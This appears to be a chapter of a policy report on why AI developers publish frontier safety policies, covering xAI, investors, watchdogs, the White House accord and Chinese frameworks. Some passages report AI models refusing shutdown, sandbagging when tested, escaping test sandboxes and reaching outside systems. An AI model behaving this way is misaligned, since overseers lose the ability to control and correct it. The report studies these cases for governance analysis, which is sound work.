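All twelve companies on METR's list published their first policy before any law required them to. If a court struck down the disclosure laws, or Congress overrode them, publication would again depend mostly on the pressures that produced those first policies. The table shows what each pressure pushes developers to do and which developers it can affect.

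| Pressure | What it asks of a developer | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Summit deadline | Publish a policy by a fixed date | Companies that agreed to the date |
| Watchdog's tracker | Keep promises already made in public | Companies with a promise on record and some concern for their reputation |
| Comparative rating | Come closer to the best existing policies | Any company the raters choose to grade |
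| Investors | Explain the risks to the business and how the company manages them | Companies raising money |
| Large customers and public buyers | Publish a policy as a condition of a contract | Companies that sell to businesses and governments |
| Industry body | Follow practices the members share | Members and companies that want to join |
| Practical help | Nothing, since it offers drafts and advice | Companies that are willing but lack the staff |

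Companies seldom explain why they published when they did, so most of the evidence comes from dates. Dates can show that a company published after some pressure began, but not that the pressure was the reason.

### The Paris deadline

Of the thirteen companies that still owed a policy after the Seoul summit, seven published one within ten months, if xAI's draft counts. None of the other six published one in the following nine months.

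Several of the documents came out very close to the summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. xAI's draft has that date in its file name. The March edition of the policy comparison by METR (2025) links to a Cohere file with "february-2025" in its name. It also links to an Amazon file whose name includes "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like an edit on 7 February and a final version on the 9th. METR seems to list policies in order of publication, and it puts Microsoft between Cohere and Amazon, so Microsoft probably published in February too. Meta and G42 come just before Cohere on the list, and Nvidia comes last. (Nvidia wasn't on the list in mid-March, but the March comparison links to its document.)

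At least three, probably four and perhaps seven of the nine companies that followed the pioneers published safety policies within a few weeks of the summit. The other two, Magic and Naver, are listed right after Google DeepMind and may have published much earlier.

Several companies published in the same few weeks, and then almost nobody did for the rest of the year. This cluster is good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published, because governments had announced it nine months earlier and it had nothing to do with any company's product schedule. Companies that signed in Seoul were already fairly willing to publish, and the EU was drafting its Code of Practice that winter, but neither fact explains the timing. The cluster is weaker evidence that the companies would otherwise have published nothing, because Microsoft or Amazon might have published later in 2025 as California's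 law approached.

Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't settle whether the promise mattered. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed and never published, but companies that didn't intend to publish may have declined to sign for that reason.

Once the deadline had passed, it put no more pressure on the six companies that had missed it, because they faced no penalty and no later date by which they had to explain themselves. A government that tries this again should set a second date, perhaps six months after the first, by which each signatory must either point to its policy or say publicly why it has none.

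### xAI from draft to legal framework

A deadline can also produce a document with very little in it. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) covered only "future models not currently in development", which excluded anything xAI was already selling or building. Its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X%", with 50% as an example, for a test on repairing laboratory protocols. xAI planned to release an updated version within three months.

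The later dates come mostly from three more of xAI's own documents: the *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which was the first version not marked as a draft; the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025); and its successor, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | xAI signs the Seoul commitments |
| 10 February 2025 | It produces the draft on the day the Paris summit opens |
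| 10 May 2025 | Its own target date passes without an update |
| 20 August 2025 | It completes the first full version |
| 29 December 2025 | It sues California over AB 2013, the law on training data |
| 30 December 2025 | It completes a version written to comply with California's SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI |
| May 2026 | Former OpenAI staff and safety groups write to prospective SpaceX investors |
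| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX lists its shares |
| 30 June 2026 | A new version of the framework takes effect, using terms from the EU Code |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains its enforcement powers |

xAI was 102 days late by its own target. The Midas Project noticed at once, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the lapse four days after the date passed. The publicity may have helped to bring about the August version. But the EU's rules for new models had begun to apply 18 days before that version, and xAI is a signatory of the Code's safety chapter, so European law explains the timing at least as well.

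Critics disagreed about what the August version contained. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* said the biggest change from the draft was that the test thresholds were gone. Gallagher credited the same version with a clear threshold, the 50% limit on lying. Both have a point, because xAI dropped the draft's tentative limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill and kept only limits on how often a model lies or answers restricted questions, rates that show little about what the model knows.

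AI Lab Watch also questioned xAI's claim that its security could stop a motivated attacker not backed by a state. A week after the policy came out, Elon Musk said an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code repository. An outside attacker could recruit such an insider, so a company that can't stop its own engineer probably can't stop the attacker either.

The cause of the December version is much clearer, because the document names the Californian act, prints the act's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote, and is dated two days before the act took effect. The same file discloses training data under AB 2013, a law that xAI had asked a court to strike down only the day before. xAI met this legal duty on time despite considering it unconstitutional, after missing its own voluntary target by more than three months.

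Some of the wording had become softer by then. In the February draft, xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" the police and other relevant agencies if it learned of an imminent threat, but in December it wrote that it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. In the draft, xAI also treated safeguards as adequate only if a model stayed within the stated thresholds, but it later wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on test results. One would expect a company to soften its promises once they had become enforceable, though xAI could have had other reasons.

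The summit draft was still useful because it gave xAI a text to revise when the law arrived. The December framework has the same two categories of risk, many of the same headings and a similar approach to testing. That starting point may be the most lasting effect the Paris deadline had on the company.

The June 2026 version moved away from numbers again. Its sections on assessing and accepting risk omit both of the December limits and mention risk tiers without saying where the tiers begin. The version took effect 33 days before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules, and it borrows the Code's four categories of risk, so the approach of European enforcement is the most likely reason for the revision.

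### Investors and the SpaceX share sale

SpaceX's share sale gave outsiders an unusual chance to put financial pressure on a developer. The May letter said that the market might not be fully accounting for xAI's downsides and sought more detail before SpaceX issued its prospectus, according to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*. The timing was sensible because a company has the most reason to answer investors before they buy shares.

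There is little sign that the letter changed anything. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX's filing that month warned investors about the EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, but any company selling shares to the American public has to describe its main risks. The sale then raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). That was the highest figure mentioned beforehand. xAI revised its framework 18 days after the listing, but it would have done so before the sale if it had wanted to reassure buyers.

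Organised shareholders had other priorities. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American asset owners, wrote to SpaceX's board about how the company would be governed (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group complained to the financial regulator that SpaceX's filing didn't mention the departure of xAI's co-founders.

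Investors may even discourage safety commitments. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024, as Gallagher recounts, that the people who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't accept safety commitments that reduce their returns. The SpaceX sale doesn't prove them right, since many buyers were probably more interested in rockets and satellites than in Grok, but it suggests that investors pay attention to AI safety mainly when it could cost them money. SpaceX listed three laws among its AI risks, and without such laws an investor has less reason to ask whether a developer follows its safety policy.

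### Trackers and ratings

Public tracking hasn't moved the companies that ignored the deadline. The original signatories missing from METR's list in March 2025 were still missing in December.

Trackers do better at getting answers from companies that already have a policy. The Midas Project runs a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to these policies and apparent breaches. In the dispute over Google's updated Deep Think mode, for example, Google mentioned further evaluations only when the group asked a second time. A week after the mode's release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer model that Gallagher thinks Deep Think had probably been running on all along. Google would most likely have published the card anyway, so the fuller reply is the only result clearly due to the Midas Project.

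Watchdog groups keep dated records of what companies promised and how they explained themselves, which few others do. These records can still be useful later to a journalist or an attorney general who needs to show that a company broke its word.

The evidence that ratings move companies to publish is harder to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the fuller frameworks from five American developers to approaching legal deadlines, although the institute would have liked to credit its own grades. It adds that the new frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

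The index also allows a rough test of whether ratings cause companies to act, because all nine companies it graded knew they would be compared in public. The five that improved their frameworks are large American companies with duties under California's law or good reason to expect them. The other four, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, still had no published policy. If ratings were the main cause, at least one of the four would probably have responded. Ratings could still affect how thorough a policy is once a company decides to write one, because a company with a D can see what a company with a B did differently.

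Ratings are also less reliable when they depend on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table appears to list xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" based on the company's survey answer. Three months earlier, xAI had released the coding model that exceeded its policy's limit on lying.

### Customers, industry bodies and practical help

Large customers, unlike raters, can refuse to buy. A bank or a health ministry could require any developer bidding for a contract to have a published safety policy, and this would reach companies too small for the state laws. There is no well-documented case of a customer getting a policy published this way, though, and some customers want fewer restrictions, which they may use their bargaining power to get. In its February 2025 draft, xAI gave safety auditors as the example of trusted users whose dangerous-looking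 requests its models might answer. The December version adds "large enterprise customers under contract". Governments seem the more promising source of pressure, because they would bear much of the cost of a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has had some influence on what safety policies contain. In its December 2025 framework, xAI cites the forum's best practices, such as its protocols for red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses). The corresponding passage in the June 2026 version mentions only the NIST and ISO standards. Neither passage shows that the forum caused anyone to publish. The forum could make a published policy a condition of membership, but that would affect only companies that wanted to join, and members might be reluctant to expel a company they do business with.

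Practical help has had a clearer result. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder Campos (2025) says that his organisation co-wrote the G42 framework. G42 appears to have published it close to the Paris summit, so the deadline was probably why it published, with SaferAI providing some of the expertise. SaferAI's high rating of the framework deserves some caution because it helped write it, but G42 did at least produce a serious document around the time it was due.

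xAI may have had similar help with its draft. The draft's tables list a blank threshold, an example figure and a reference score for each test, much like METR's template for pre-frontier developers, and two of the biology tests have the same expert scores in both documents. xAI could have taken these from the published research, however, so the resemblance doesn't show that it used the template. For the later framework, the company names SecureBio, NIST, RAND and another expert group as having helped it identify the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its models should refuse to assist with.

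METR provides free drafts and a standing offer of advice, so companies can't use difficulty as an excuse for not writing a policy, but this help won't persuade a company that doesn't want one.

### Mistral

Mistral has faced more of these pressures than almost any other developer without a policy, including the Seoul promise, METR's list and a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. In July 2026, 17 months after the Seoul deadline, the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a policy, and there is no later record of one.

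Mistral has also signed the entire EU Code, but the Code requires signatories to give a full framework only to the AI Office and to publish at most a summary. Mistral could therefore satisfy the regulator with a complete framework and publish nothing.

Mistral would still be breaking its Seoul promise to publish a safety policy if it kept the policy confidential. A few officials could check the company's work, but researchers couldn't compare the policy with others, and customers or employees couldn't tell whether Mistral had departed from it.

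Outsiders don't know which of three situations Mistral is in:

- It has a full framework and has given it to the AI Office. Publishing a redacted version would then take very little work, and a refusal would be hard to excuse.
- It has no model that poses systemic risk, so it owes the AI Office no framework. It could still keep its promise with a short policy of the kind METR drafted for pre-frontier developers.
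- It has such a model but no adequate framework. That would be a breach for the Commission to deal with.

Mistral could clear up most of this by saying whether it has notified the Commission of a model that poses systemic risk. Journalists and public buyers should ask it that, because the question is much harder to answer vaguely than whether the company takes safety seriously.

The Code may have made publication less likely. A company that already has to satisfy a regulator gains little by releasing a document that critics can score and competitors can read. OpenAI publishes its European summary, but in a document that California requires it to publish anyway. If Mistral passed California's thresholds for compute and revenue, it would have to publish such a document too, whatever the Code allows.

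### The White House accord

The newest voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

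The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
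- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also promise that their models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached external systems.

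None of the four layers requires a company to publish a safety policy, or even the auditor's findings. All six companies already had a published policy, so the accord did not reduce the number of developers without one. It could improve the checking of existing policies, where SaferAI had found most companies weak. For instance, in its December 2025 framework, xAI had the people responsible for reducing each risk also audit that work. Under the accord, xAI would need a team to check the controls, an outsider to check them again and a board committee to read the results.

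But the accord gives no date for any of this, so nobody could show that a company was late. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but one signatory could hire a demanding evaluator with full access to its logs while another paid a consultant to read its internal reports. Both could say they had an outside assessment. The Seoul commitments had no penalty either, but they set a deadline and required a public document, so METR could list the companies that failed to comply.

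The accord itself provides no penalty for a company that doesn't meet its commitments. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The main remaining risk for a company is that a state attorney general could try to sue it under general consumer law for misleading people by advertising controls it doesn't have.

It will be hard to tell whether the accord has worked, because other promises and laws require some of the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged that September to admit embedded evaluators, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that the accord had worked. It would be better evidence if Meta or Nvidia named an outside auditor in 2027 and published the auditor's conclusions, since Illinois law would not yet require either company to do so.

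The accord may prove most useful to legislators. The six leaders agreed that these controls are critical "regardless of whether this is required", and that it may eventually make sense to write them into law. A company whose leader signed the accord will find it harder to tell a legislature that independent audits are unnecessary or impossible.

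## Chinese developers and the Chinese frameworks

No Chinese company is on METR's list of published policies, yet Chan writes in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* that "open source AI models are overwhelmingly dominated by Chinese AI companies". In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for front-end coding (The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026)). A developer's decisions before release matter more for a model like this than for one whose weights the company keeps.

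Three Chinese companies promised a policy under the Seoul commitments: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. None is known to have published one, while twelve of the other seventeen signatories have. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the eight signatories without a policy would be 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18, or about 5%. Three companies are too few to prove much, but something about their situation probably matters. Magic and Nvidia signed as late as MiniMax and 01.AI and did publish, so signing late isn't a good explanation.

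### What each company has published

| Company | Safety policy | Other evidence of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | Answered the Future of Life Institute's survey; released GLM-5.3 in stages |
| MiniMax | None by December 2025 | Outside tests found that its models' cyber risk rose and then fell |
| 01.AI | None by December 2025 | Little on record |
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | Has worked on stopping agents from cheating on their tasks |
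| Moonshot | Not on METR's list in December 2025 | Reported to have curbed cyber offence in Kimi in October 2026 |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | Discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave |
| Tencent | Not on METR's list in December 2025 | Little on record |
| ByteDance | Not on METR's list in December 2025 | Reported to have set up a data and safety department in August 2026 |

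The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside reviews of those tests. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The institute credited Z.ai with some useful preparation for incidents and some protection against threats from models used inside the company. The institute doesn't grade the other five companies in the table, so outsiders know less about them.

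Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the clearest case of a Chinese company changing a release because of a severe risk. The model had found vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

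Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders time to fix flaws, but Z.ai had not published a policy stating which test results would keep the weights closed or what had to happen before it released them. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it was waiting for evidence or just letting some weeks pass.

A developer may keep a model closed for reasons other than safety. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the reason for the closed release was most likely commercial, because Alibaba sells cloud computing and wants customers to use it.

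ByteDance's new department is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team and finds, generates and cleans training data and evaluates its quality. That work can make a model safer, for instance by removing hazardous material, but TechNode doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities.

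Moonshot seems to have acted after outsiders found problems. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits (Webster). In August, K3 also got around the sandbox, or sealed test environment, in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). At the end of October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reported that Moonshot was curbing cyber offence. K3's weights had been publicly available for three months by then.

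### What the Chinese rules ask for

Chinese documents use one word for both safety and security, and many treat a model that helps an attacker and one that produces forbidden political content as parts of the same problem. So readers have to check which of the two a given duty concerns.

| Instrument | Status | What it asks of a developer | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI services, August 2023 | Binding | Pass a security assessment and register public services that could influence opinion | Content |
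| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | Test models for severe threats, disclose their abilities and limits, protect data and infrastructure | Severe risks and security |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Be able to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents | Loss of control in use |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Match safeguards to graded risks, from design to withdrawal | Both |

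Companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished writing the 2023 rules, which shows that the government can delay a product. But according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, the Communist Party's definition of safety makes up a substantial part of the CAC's tests for models. A model could pass by refusing to discuss banned subjects and still give useful help with a cyberattack. The rules also fit hosted services much better than downloadable weights, which people can run on their own computers or abroad.

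Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that parts of the text were identical to the Seoul commitments. The AI Safety Commitments go further on data security and include a line on safety measures for open-source projects. However, they lack the central part of the Seoul text, in which companies set red lines and say what they will do if a model crosses one. A company can therefore keep its promise to test a model without deciding beforehand what result would stop a release.

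The commitments may carry more weight than a voluntary pledge would in the West. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry organised the work. Singer notes that earlier recommendations from this alliance formed the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In February 2026, thirteen companies signed further commitments on AI agents (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

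### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024. The first version included a scenario in which a future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control as a principle.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of this as a present danger. It describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into a real outside system to improve their scores. The last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. TC260 also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

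TC260 criticises both closed and open model releases. It writes that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards, while users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer can't update every copy. This account of the trade-off is fair, and it is frank given how much Chinese companies depend on open weights.

The same framework covers subjects that no Western safety policy would. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, these include threats to the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. TC260 also lists other countries' export controls as a risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. A company could comply with most of the framework and still do little about biological weapons, so an outsider would need to know which parts it had followed.

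Version 3.0 grades an AI system's risks on five levels, taking into account where people use it, how capable it is and how widely they use it. Western capability thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do. The Chinese method works well for a chatbot in a hospital, where the same model is more dangerous than in a game. It works less well for a new open-weight model, because nobody knows at release where people will use it.

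The framework isn't law, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a yardstick regulators can use when they supervise companies. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents.

### Testing by the state

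Chinese officials describe a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). If this system worked well, it could find a dangerous model even if the developer had published no safety policy. An official from a CAC technical centre told the same broadcaster that regular expert tests still had to be set up, covering safety guardrails, poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components.

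CAICT has gone furthest in publicly evaluating models. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, placing two in its high-risk class, nine at medium risk, three at low risk and one in the lowest class (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). In separate tests, it found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

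In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects, and it has usually published results without naming the models. Such testing may help a ministry decide which company to call in, but it doesn't help a foreign hospital choose a model to download.

### The Shanghai framework

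The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety policy comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The laboratory has since used it to test models in seven areas:

- cyber offence;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that models carry out without control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
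- self-replication;
- collusion between models.

Each area has a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where a developer can release it and keep monitoring it. If a model is between the two lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If a model crosses the red line, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

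This follows the if-then pattern of the Western policies, with an added buffer. The list covers more areas than most companies' policies, including collusion, for which few Western policies have a threshold, and manipulation, which the EU Code also includes. The Western policies are clearer about stopping, because several specify separately when a developer must stop development and when it must stop only release.

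In the laboratory's tests, every recent frontier model was in the green or yellow zone. These results are reassuring only if the red lines, which the laboratory helped to choose, are in the right place.

Any developer could adopt the Shanghai framework as its own policy, much as it could adopt METR's example. Doing so would remove the excuse that the Western templates don't suit Chinese conditions. The framework could also influence official standards, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026.

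### What Concordia's monitoring found

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests models from many companies and gives each a Risk Index. It launched version 2.0 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. The next update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

That is a much steeper rise than in the platform's earlier results, which *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives by type of risk:

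| Type of risk | Rise in the highest Risk Index over a year, earlier edition |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

These percentages are the highest index that any model had reached so far. Safer models released later can't lower the figure, so it shows the risk of the worst model rather than a typical one. The index is also not a probability of harm. Part of the rise in July could come from changes to the tests, since Concordia had just replaced the platform's first version.

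In the earlier results, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in every area, while the cyber risk of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell. So some Chinese developers had apparently improved their safeguards without publishing a policy. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tested, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated.

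### Why there are no published policies

The most obvious explanation is that Chinese law doesn't reward publication, but that can't be the whole explanation, because all twelve companies with a policy published their first one before any law required it. A Chinese company has to satisfy officials, who can inspect its work in private. The Future of Life Institute contrasts this with the Western emphasis on public documents. The lack of a legal duty also doesn't excuse the three companies that promised to publish.

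Foreign law has put little pressure on Chinese developers so far. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are well above California's revenue threshold, so they would have to publish a framework if they trained a model above the state's compute threshold and its law applied to them. Suppose Kimi K3 uses 50 billion active parameters for each token and Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens (both figures are guesses). Training would have taken 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations, which is just over the European compute threshold and far below California's. A Chinese developer is therefore more likely to face a legal duty in Europe first, though the EU Code would let it keep most of its framework confidential.

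Companies that release open weights have a commercial reason to avoid firm thresholds. Moonshot had so little computing power that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, according to Scientific American. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model instead. Webster adds that open releases help Chinese start-ups attract investment and staff. A threshold above which the weights must stay closed would hurt such a company's business more than OpenAI's. This reason can't be decisive, though, because Meta and Nvidia have published both safety policies and open-weight models.

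A shortage of safety staff is the weakest explanation. It might apply to a start-up, but Magic is also a start-up and has a policy, and ByteDance and Alibaba can afford to hire a few people to write one.

Uncertainty about the government's position may matter more. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker argues that severe risks have risen on Beijing's agenda but that officials haven't made up their minds about them. Xi Jinping told the July conference to encourage open source and to guard against loss of control. If a company published red lines now, they could turn out next year to be stricter or looser than official policy. Waiting is safer, and I suspect that this and the lack of a legal duty explain more than the other reasons. If so, one clear request from the CAC could produce several policies within months.

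### Managing the risks without a policy

Chinese companies may manage severe risks reasonably well and not write about it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's changes to Kimi show that companies can respond to a danger without publishing a threshold first. Webster has also heard Chinese experts argue that a country about six months behind will see American companies run into trouble first and can then change course.

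CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, though the model seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. A separate evaluation found the model a few months behind the leaders in ability and far behind them in safety (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The advantage of following American developers doesn't help when they discover a problem after a model's weights are already public.

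A company could show that it manages the risks well without publishing a full policy. Any of these would be good evidence:

- a model paper with tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, including how hard the testers tried and, for an open-weight model, the results with its refusals trained away;
- a release that the company delayed or cancelled, together with the result that caused it;
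- a CAICT report that names the model and covers the severe risks in its new benchmark;
- an outside evaluator's account of what it tested before release and what the company changed.
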